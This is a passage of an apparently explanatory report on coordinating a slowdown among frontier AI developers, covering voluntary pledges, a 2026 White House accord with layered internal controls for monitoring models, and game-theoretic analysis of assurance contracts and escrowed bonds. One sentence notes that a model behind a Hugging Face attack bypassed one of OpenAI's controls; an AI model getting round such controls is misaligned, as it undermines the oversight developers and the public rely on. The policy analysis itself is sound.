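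*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but rivals can't rely on undisclosed work.

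In May 2024, 16 companies made a pledge at a summit in Seoul that came closer to limiting development, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep the pledge by setting them high. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR counted 12 that had done so by about then, including xAI, which had published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

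### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stricter promise by itself in a policy it introduced in 2023, committing to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

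A developer in the running example would probably treat an unconditional promise this way if its rivals had not matched it. Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast after the change, which suggests that customers did not punish it much. If so, *R* was small compared with what Anthropic stood to lose by pausing alone.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so. This is weaker than a promise. The condition protects Anthropic from slowing down alone, but it also makes Anthropic's slowdown depend on inspections that did not yet exist.

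### From private worry to public agreement

The staff statement of July 2026 came closest to creating common knowledge. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so each of these companies could see that senior people at its rivals were worried too.

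The statement did not commit any company to slow down, and the people who added comments spoke only for themselves. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. That is equally consistent with a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement can't create much common knowledge if its terms are secret, because a developer that can't read them doesn't know what its rivals have promised to do. In August the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

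Amodei's September plan for a slower pace included one unconditional promise, to admit embedded evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

Altman's reply was specific enough for others to check, and OpenAI's narrower arrangements show that it has only partly kept the promise. Musk's agreement is much harder to test, because rivals can't tell from a general wish for a slower pace what he would stop doing. ABC News lists several reasons to doubt that the companies would act together, including competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

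### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as it is Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

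The accord calls for four layers of control. It sets no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
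| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

None of the accord's layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. The December dates apply to setting up the controls, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal to each company, so one company's could be weaker than a rival's.

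The accord also asked for some things the companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading developers had internal controls before they signed, and that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed one of OpenAI's controls. A promise to continue existing work changes a developer's payoffs only if the developer would otherwise have stopped.

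*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The threat of a stricter law could deter breaches, but the threat is weak because Trump has resisted calls for new rules.

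The signatories do not agree on what the accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start", with David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who treated the job as done. Everyone knows that all six companies signed, but not whether any of them saw signing as a step towards slowing down.

The accord may still help the companies negotiate. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and at the December meeting they turned a general text into tasks with dates. Andrew Ferguson, who was suspicious of an antitrust exemption when he was FTC chairman, attended as a vice chair of the task force. His presence may make federal action against such meetings less likely, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

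### How much a six-week delay is worth

Anthropic went beyond a promise by delaying its next model, and it made a real sacrifice to do so. But the delay gains very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals can continue all of their work.

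The delay may be worth more as evidence about Anthropic. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic would hold back if others did. Suppose also that a developer willing to do this would have a 60 per cent chance of delaying, while one that plans to race would have a 10 per cent chance. Seeing the delay then raises the rival's estimate from 50 to 86 per cent, which is above the 71 per cent threshold in the earlier stag hunt. A speech that both kinds of developer would give leaves the estimate at 50 per cent.

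However, a developer that plans to race may also have reasons to delay, such as pleasing regulators or fixing a security problem it had to fix anyway. If it would delay 40 per cent of the time, the rival's estimate rises only to 60 per cent and the rival still races. The same doubt applies to Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could make safety decisions with confidence. OpenAI gave up something, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

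Neither company has promised to make a similar sacrifice again, so rivals have to guess whether either will. They would have a clearer reason to respond if Anthropic offered to extend a delay month by month, as long as inspectors confirmed that others had also slowed.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Companies in older industries have made joint safety promises for long enough that researchers can measure the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared public anger and strict new laws. In 1988 their main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. The association did not require outside certification for many years, and it did not publicly expel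 anyone for breaking the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members. This suggests that some joined to benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work it required.

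Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for companies choosing whether to take part. They estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that participation cut accidents by roughly two thirds. This may be because an explosion costs the company that causes it a great deal, while other people bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest.

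The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear operators' own inspection body, can put more pressure on its members. Its inspectors regularly visit and grade every plant. INPO does not publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and a plant with a poor grade may pay more for insurance. INPO also has the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down.

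*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, shows how much this support can matter. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal agency shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management had still not changed enough, and the company's top executives soon left.

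Automatic emergency shutdowns at US reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Nobody can say exactly how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules in those years.

| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | White House accord |
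|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Inspectors who visit all members | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who sees the results | Mostly the company itself | INPO, other chief executives and the insurer | The company's board committee |
| Pressure to comply | Reputation and a threat of expulsion | Peers, insurance costs and a regulator that can shut plants | Reputation and a possible future law |
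| Measured effect | More toxic pollution, fewer accidents | Fewer emergency shutdowns, cause uncertain | None yet |

The accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. The six companies could make it more like INPO by hiring one evaluator to grade them all and show the grades to every company's board. The grades would have to cover safety but not capability, because news that a rival is close behind can make a developer hurry.

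Even then, AI developers would have a harder task than the nuclear operators. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so a careful operator lost little business to a careless one and the gain from defecting was small. When the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for the oil industry, it noted that oil companies might be reluctant to reveal secrets to competitors. It wanted the new body to supplement government regulation.

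### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on AI companies will lose their independence. If they earn much less than the engineers around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in that company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

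Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but thinks it comes second to his commercial aims. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause, which supports the claim about revising them. The worry about evaluators' pay is weaker when they take no money from the company, as Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but they could still hope for jobs there.

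In his November essay, Amodei gives a partial reply. He believes a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top" by making good practices attractive for others to copy. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

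In the running example, this strategy can work if enough talent and business move from racing developers to restrained ones. Suppose a developer that races alone loses 20 to its restrained rival. Racing alone is then worth 55 and restraining alone 30, so the game becomes a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 50 per cent. Restraint becomes dominant if the racer loses 30, but both developers still race if it loses only 10. Amodei's evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting and concerns practices that other companies could adopt without falling behind. Engineers who like a company's safety research may be less keen to join one that has stopped training new models.

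Amodei and his critics also agree on more than the dispute suggests. Amodei and Karpf both want the state to have power over the companies, though Karpf, who made his case in September, does not want the industry to shape the rules. In November, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would let the government block training. No American law yet limits the pace of development, so company promises are the only limits for now. They could do harm if politicians treat them as a reason not to legislate, and Sacks's response to the accord shows that this is a real danger.

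## Making pledges bind only when enough rivals sign

Two developers that have each promised to hold back if the other does can wait for each other indefinitely. An assurance contract avoids this problem by binding its signers only if enough others sign. Nobody has to go first, because signers remain free to race until the pledge takes effect.

### What signing is worth

Suppose that in the running example the pledge binds only if both developers sign, and that somebody then enforces it.

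| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 60, 60 | 35, 35 |
| **A refuses** | 35, 35 | 35, 35 |

If B refuses, the pledge never takes effect and A gets 35 whether or not it signed. If B signs, A gets 60 by signing too and 35 by refusing. A therefore never loses by signing, and gains 25 if B also signs. If A had pledged unconditionally, it would get only 10 when B refused.

The contract works only if it is enforced. It removes the risk of being the only developer to hold back, but not the temptation to cheat. Once both developers have signed, they face the original payoffs again, and each can gain 15 by racing if the other keeps its word.

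Weak enforcement can make signing a mistake. In the next table, any signer that races incurs a penalty, even if the other signer races too.

| Expected penalty | What two signers do | Payoff to each | Compared with not signing (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race | 35 | No difference |
| 10 | Both race and pay | 25 | Worse |
| 20 | Both restrain, or both race and pay | 60 or 15 | Depends on trust |
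| 30 | Both restrain | 60 | Better |

With a penalty of 20, the signers are in a stag hunt. If they lose confidence in each other, they end up with less than if they had never signed. Signing is safe only if the penalty exceeds 25 or an enforcer can stop a breach as it happens. A pledge with such terms is also the kind of formal pact that carries the most antitrust risk.

### Why a free pledge can still fail

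The idea comes from research on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) consider neighbours who want a streetlight. Each contributes any amount, and a collector buys the light if the total covers its cost or returns everyone's money if it doesn't. Economists usually expect such collections to raise too little, because each neighbour hopes that others will pay. Bagnoli and Lipman show that this scheme leads to an efficient result in every equilibrium that meets two reasonable conditions: nobody makes a choice that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and the equilibrium survives small mistakes.

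The tests matter because other equilibria exist. If A is certain that B will refuse to sign, A loses nothing by refusing too, so both refusing is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because A should sign if it sees any chance that B will.

However, even a small cost of signing turns the signing stage into a stag hunt of its own, although a much easier one than the race. Suppose each developer has to spend 2 on lawyers and on reassuring its investors, whether or not the other signs. A then gets 58 if both sign and 33 if it signs alone, so it should sign only if it thinks B is more than 8 per cent likely to sign. If signing costs 10, that threshold rises to 40 per cent.

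*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident may stay at home for fear that too few others will help and the effort will be wasted, or because enough others will build the dike anyway. In the AI race, these two motives correspond to the loss of 25 from restraining alone and the gain of 15 from defecting. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up, nobody's effort is wasted, but residents can still leave the work to others. If the mayor requires everyone to agree, no resident can stay at home and still get a dike. But residents who doubt that everyone else will agree will not walk to the town hall, so their doubt is self-fulfilling.

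Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else. They say that small gaps in this knowledge do little harm in the simplest case, but that people who know less may contribute too little. AI developers don't know much about each other's payoffs, and some may not want joint restraint at all.

### Paying signers if the pledge fails

In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. In the running example, suppose a foundation offers 5 to a developer that signs when its rival does not. Signing alone now brings 40 instead of 35, and signing together still brings 60. Signing is better whatever the rival does, so a developer no longer has to guess. If signing costs 2, any payment above 2 is enough.

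Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a campaign that asks a donor for $80 toward a public good worth $100 to him. If the campaign fails, he gets his money back with a bonus from the sponsor, so he has reason to donate whether he expects it to succeed or fail. If the scheme works as intended, the sponsor never pays the bonus.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested such bonuses on 280 American students. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and everyone could see the contributions as they came in. If the group succeeded, every student, even one who had given nothing, received an amount between 20 and 100 that only that student knew.

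| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall of failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, although their success rates did not differ statistically significantly. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed, apparently because people took the slow start to mean that others would not give. In those failed campaigns, about 22 per cent of students contributed nothing, compared with about 8 per cent in failed campaigns with a bonus. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, many people waited until the last seconds and some campaigns just missed the target. The early bonus reduced this problem and cost the sponsor less.

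Even with the better bonus, a third of the campaigns failed, although every project was worth much more than it cost. The results also apply only partly to AI. The students handed over money that the organiser could keep or return, so nobody could go back on a contribution. A developer that signs a pledge hands over nothing unless it also leaves a deposit, so it could sign because of the bonus and still break the pledge later.

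A bonus also cannot win over a developer that prefers the race to joint restraint. If one required developer refuses, the sponsor pays all the others and gets no agreement. If the bonus is too large (above 50 in the two-developer example), the developers do better by arranging for one of them to refuse and sharing the other's bonus. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok claims only that his idea can supply some types of public goods.

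One of the developers could offer the bonus itself. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses, because they run less risk of having to pay them, and that investors can therefore treat the offer as a sign of quality. A developer that offered to pay its rivals if the pledge failed would similarly show that it expected them to sign, because it would lose money if they didn't.

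### How many developers must sign

When there are two developers, both have to sign, but when there are more, somebody must decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose five developers are racing, and the payoffs rise in equal steps between those of the original example as more of them restrain themselves.

| Developers that restrain | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that races |
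|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 35 | 65 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 60 | – |

If the pledge requires all five signatures, each developer is pivotal, meaning that its signature decides whether the pledge takes effect. When the other four sign, a developer gets 60 by signing and 35 by refusing, so nobody can free-ride. But any developer can block the agreement, either because it wants to race or because it hopes for concessions. The other four gain 25 each from the pledge, so a holdout could demand up to 100 from them for its signature.

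If four signatures are enough, one developer can stay out and get 75 while the others get 47.5. None of the four signers has a reason to refuse, since the pledge would then fail and everyone would get 35. The difficulty is deciding who stays out, because every developer would like to. If they choose independently and none has a special claim to stay out, each signs with a probability of about 77 per cent in equilibrium, and the pledge takes effect only about two-thirds of the time.

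A pledge that binds once three developers sign is useless here. The three would each get 35, the same as if everyone raced. A fourth developer has no reason to join them, since it gets 65 by staying out and 47.5 by joining.

Whether to require four signatures or five depends largely on how likely a determined holdout is. If four developers sign and one stays out, the five get 53 each on average. If all five must sign, they get 60 each if there is no such holdout and 35 if there is one. Requiring all five is therefore better for the average developer if the chance of a determined holdout is below 28 per cent, even assuming that a four-signature rule always succeeds.

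*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested this choice on 196 students in Hamburg. In each of ten rounds, each member of a group of four received 20 units, and every unit given to the group paid 0.4 units to each member. Before giving anything, players could join an agreement that forced its members to give all 20. If all four joined, each ended the round with 32. If only three joined and the fourth gave nothing, the three had 24 each and the fourth had 44.

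| Members required | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds in which all four joined | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four, or at least three in a second attempt | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

Lowering the requirement made no statistically significant difference to how often groups reached an agreement, but contributions were clearly lowest when three members were enough. Players were less willing to join under that rule, especially after a round in which three had joined and one had stayed out. The two-step rule did about as well as requiring everyone, but groups that reached its second step formed fewer agreements than groups that needed only three members from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players had learned from the failed first attempt that somebody meant to free-ride.

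This is fairly good evidence for trying to get everyone to sign first. But it comes from small groups of identical players with perfect enforcement, and AI developers, though few, are not identical and have no perfect enforcement. Just as important, 43 per cent of rounds under the strictest rule ended without an agreement, even though players could not lose by joining.

Other evidence is less favourable to thresholds. In an experiment that people played only once, *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009) finds that thresholds imposed from outside at best did not help and often made matters worse, regardless of their level or how much money people got back. Repetition may have helped the Hamburg groups, because players could learn how their partners behaved. Leading AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly, but they might face a pledge to stop at a dangerous capability only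 once.

Governments have long used participation thresholds in environmental treaties. Gerber and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions, to take effect. An AI pledge could likewise require a minimum number of developers and a minimum share of the computing power used for AI. With only a minimum number, the pledge could take effect without the leading developer, whose restraint may matter most.

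How strict the limit is could also depend on how many developers sign. Bagnoli and Lipman find that a single round of contributions no longer guarantees an efficient result when neighbours can buy several streetlights, so they propose a sequence of rounds. Developers could similarly agree to delay release by 30 days, then open a new pledge for another 30. Each step has to be large enough that a developer cannot do slightly less than its share and still get nearly all the benefit. A vague pledge in which each developer slows down as much as it thinks right does not meet this requirement.

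### Deadline, secrecy and exit

A pledge without a deadline gives developers little reason to sign today. While they wait, each gets 35 a round instead of 60, and the technology may change so much that the agreed limit no longer makes sense. A deadline helps, but it can also cause a late rush, as it did among the students who waited until the last seconds. Extra benefits for early signers could spread the signatures out. In a group of five companies, the organiser could also avoid the rush by having them all sign at one meeting.

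Keeping names secret until enough developers have signed protects a company from looking weak to its investors if the pledge fails. When the last required signature arrives, the organiser can publish all the names at once, which makes the agreement common knowledge. But people often cooperate because they see others doing so, and secrecy removes this encouragement.

The organiser could publish the number of signatures without the names, but whether this helps depends on the threshold. If all five developers must sign and four have done so, the last one learns that it would give up 25 by refusing. If only four are needed, the fifth developer learns from the same count that it can race against four restrained rivals.

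Signers also need to know how they can leave. A right to withdraw before the pledge takes effect makes signing less risky, but late withdrawals could keep the pledge from reaching its threshold. Once the pledge has taken effect, a notice period can protect the other signers. Suppose all five signatures are required, a departing developer must keep to the limit until its notice runs out, and the pledge then ends for everyone. A developer that leaves openly never gets to race alone and goes from 60 to 35, so it has no reason to leave unless its circumstances have changed. If the pledge instead continues with four members, the first developer to leave gets 75, which gives all five a reason to leave first.

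These rules work only for developers that leave openly. A developer that cheats in secret gives no notice, so the pledge also needs inspections.

### A pledge for AI researchers

Employees of AI companies could sign conditional pledges too. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge in which each signer would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every leading company signed too. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests surveying researchers on what they would accept.

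The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. An organiser would check where signers work but keep their names secret until the threshold is met. Until then, a website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies.

Because the threshold applies to each company separately, no company's staff would have to stop while a rival's staff carried on. But too few signatures at any one company would block the whole pledge. If each company had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching its threshold, the chance that all seven did so would be about 21 per cent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to about 33 per cent, but it could put off Western researchers who fear that China would catch up.

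The first practical problem is verifying signers' identities, since outsiders could otherwise inflate the numbers with false signatures. But verification could reveal signers to their employers, and the proposal's author sees no way to verify a work email address without some risk. Encryption could keep the names hidden until enough people had signed, but the organiser would still have to confirm that each signer worked where they said.

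Signers could also lose their jobs or go without pay during the stoppage. Many hold shares that they would lose by leaving. The proposal estimates that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the US were educated abroad. Those on an H-1B work visa who lose their job have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny. Signers who keep their word face these risks, so the threshold does nothing to reduce them.

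The proposal includes no penalty for signers who keep working after the threshold is met. Publishing their names would put some pressure on them, but a researcher with a family and an expiring visa might reasonably decide that the stoppage can succeed without one more person. If many signers reasoned this way, the stoppage would be much smaller than the number of signatures suggested.

Paying signers if the pledge failed would not solve this. People who expected it to fail would sign for the money, so the count would no longer show how many were willing to make a sacrifice. The count is useful largely because signing is risky. The July staff statement, by contrast, asked nobody to stop work. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the effort to collect signatures seems to have concentrated on senior staff, who may be harder to replace than their colleagues but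 also tend to have more to lose.

Even a successful stoppage might slow AI less than its supporters hope. In the comments on the proposal, one reader argued that capabilities may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect. The same reader estimated that less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to join too.

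The author thinks the pledge could be worthwhile even if it never takes effect. If many researchers signed, governments would see that they are willing to make sacrifices for a slower pace. If few signed, the case for letting the industry regulate itself would be weaker. The second inference is doubtful, because a researcher may refuse to sign for fear of losing a visa and still want strict regulation.

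### Threshold pledges in practice

No assurance contract to slow AI development appears to be in force among companies or researchers. The person who made the May proposal could not lead it and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. Fortune reported in July that companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same terms at the same time. A threshold can make the terms take effect for everyone at once, but it does not provide a way to verify the slowdown.

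Members of the public can already sign one threshold pledge about AI. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, asks people to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty, and the organisers will set a date only if 100,000 people sign. They say a small march can send the wrong message, and *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the page's designer, adds that small protests may not achieve anything. A march suits an assurance contract well because people have little reason to break the pledge, since staying at home gains them only a free day. The pledge has no deadline, and the organisers say reaching the target could take months or years.

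A union vote offers researchers a threshold with legal force. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind's London office will soon vote on whether to unionise. If more vote for the union than against, it will negotiate for all 1,200 employees there, including those who voted no. The organisers want a right to refuse some projects, mainly military ones, on ethical grounds, but have not asked for slower development. A union at one company could also do little about a rival whose staff had no union.

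Companies that say they would slow down if others did could turn those statements into an assurance contract by agreeing on a limit and a list of required signers. They would still need a way to stop a signer from racing once the others were bound.

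## Setting bonds and escrowed penalties

A bond is one way to hold signers to a pledge. It is money or another asset that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the pledge. Usually a neutral third party holds the asset until the pledge ends, an arrangement called escrow.

### How a deposit makes a promise credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by making some of their own choices more expensive. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he does. Paying more would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

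Schelling's buyer uses the bet to pressure the seller, but a developer can use the same device to reassure a rival. If the developer loses a deposit of 30 by racing, then racing while its rival holds back leaves it with 45, less than the 60 it gets from joint restraint. The rival can check the deposit and doesn't have to judge the developer's sincerity.

Oliver Williamson applied this idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that builds a specialised factory for one customer will lose money if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by offering a "hostage", which it forfeits if it cancels. Williamson warned that whoever holds a hostage may look for an excuse to keep it, so the best hostages are worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

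Performance bonds are an everyday version. US law requires builders on most large federal projects to provide one. An insurer promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the builder fails to do the work. If the insurer has to pay, it then tries to recover the money from the builder. Instead of locking up cash, the builder has to convince the insurer that it can finish the job.

McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, writes that penalties must be large enough to deter breaches and that somebody must impose them. A bond makes penalties easier to impose because the holder already has the money. A developer that breaks its pledge also gains much less by delaying the case, because it does not get its bond back on time however long the case takes. As with fines, the bonds in the following examples must be twice as large if inspectors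 catch only half of all breaches.

### What to do with a forfeited bond

Suppose both developers in the running example deposit a bond, *F*. If one races while the other keeps its word, the holder destroys the racing developer's bond. If both race, both get their bonds back. Racing alone is now worth 75 − *F*, and the other payoffs are unchanged. As with a conditional promise backed by reputation, restraint is the best reply to restraint if *F* is above 15 but never becomes dominant. The trust threshold is:

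25 / (10 + *F*)

Now suppose the holder pays the forfeited bond to the developer that kept its word. Racing alone is again worth 75 − *F*, but restraining alone is worth 10 + *F*. If *F* is between 15 and 25, the trust threshold is:

(25 − *F*) / 10

Above 25, restraint is dominant.

| Bond | Trust threshold if the holder destroys it | Trust threshold if the rival receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restraint is never worthwhile | Restraint is never worthwhile |
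| 16 | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 83% | 50% |
| 26 | 69% | Restraint is dominant |
| 40 | 50% | Restraint is dominant |
| 100 | 23% | Restraint is dominant |

Paying a developer's forfeited bond to its rival does more than destroying it, because developers race both to get ahead and to avoid being left behind. Destroying the bond only makes getting ahead less attractive, while paying it out also protects a developer that holds back when its rival races. With a bond of 30, that developer gets 40, more than the 35 it would have gotten by racing too.

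Compensation gives the same thresholds as an expected fine of the same size. But if both developers race, each still gets 35, while a fine would leave both worse off than if they had never signed. Compensation is also simple to administer, because a racing developer's bond always goes to its rival. If both race, the payments cancel out, and nobody has to decide who raced first.

If compensation exceeds 50, a developer gets more when its rival cheats than when both keep their word, so it has a reason to provoke or invent a breach. The agreement can avoid this by sending part of a large bond to a third party. Suppose the bond is 60 and, after a breach, the holder pays 30 to the rival and 30 to a charity. Racing alone is then worth 15 and restraining alone is worth 40. Restraint is dominant, and neither developer profits from being betrayed.

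Smaller bonds can be enough when there are more developers. In the previous section's example with five, a bond of just over 15 makes restraint dominant if the holder divides forfeited bonds equally among the developers that kept their word. With bonds of 16, a developer that held back alone would collect the other four bonds and end up with 74, so this rule also needs a limit on compensation.

### Deposits in theory and in the laboratory

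Gerber and Wichardt, two of the economists behind the Hamburg experiment on participation rules, had earlier designed a deposit scheme for climate treaties in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007). Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody is bound. If everyone pays, players get their deposits back only if they contribute their agreed share.

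The deposit has to exceed what a player saves by contributing nothing. In the Hamburg game, 20 units given to the group returned 8 to the giver, so keeping them saved 12, whatever the other players did. A deposit above 12 would therefore make contributing the dominant strategy. In the AI example, the saving is larger if the rival races, so a deposit on the same terms must exceed 25.

If the institution keeps even a small fee from each deposit, nobody paying can become an equilibrium, just as a small disadvantage to signing can keep developers from signing a pledge. So somebody still has to bring all the signers together.

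Players must also be able to afford both the deposit and the contribution. Suppose a player has 100 units and gets back 0.4 for each unit it gives. It can promise at most 62.5, because it needs the other 37.5 for the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt point out that an overambitious plan can fail for this reason alone. They suggest smaller steps, with the institution returning the deposits after each one so that players can reuse the money.

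Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits of this kind in the laboratory. When an agreement required everyone to join, groups achieved nearly all the possible gains. When it required only some players to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made matters worse. This fits the Hamburg results, where groups also did better when everyone had to join.

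In a later experiment, reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits helped even when they were too small to deter cheating. The agreements also stayed highly effective when players were unsure how much they would gain from cooperating. Cherry and McEvoy think paying a deposit helps players coordinate, for example because it may show that a player means to cooperate. A small bond might help developers in a stag hunt in the same way. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has far more to gain by cheating than a participant in an experiment, so a bond below 15 would be a poor safeguard.

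### When an agreement has an end date

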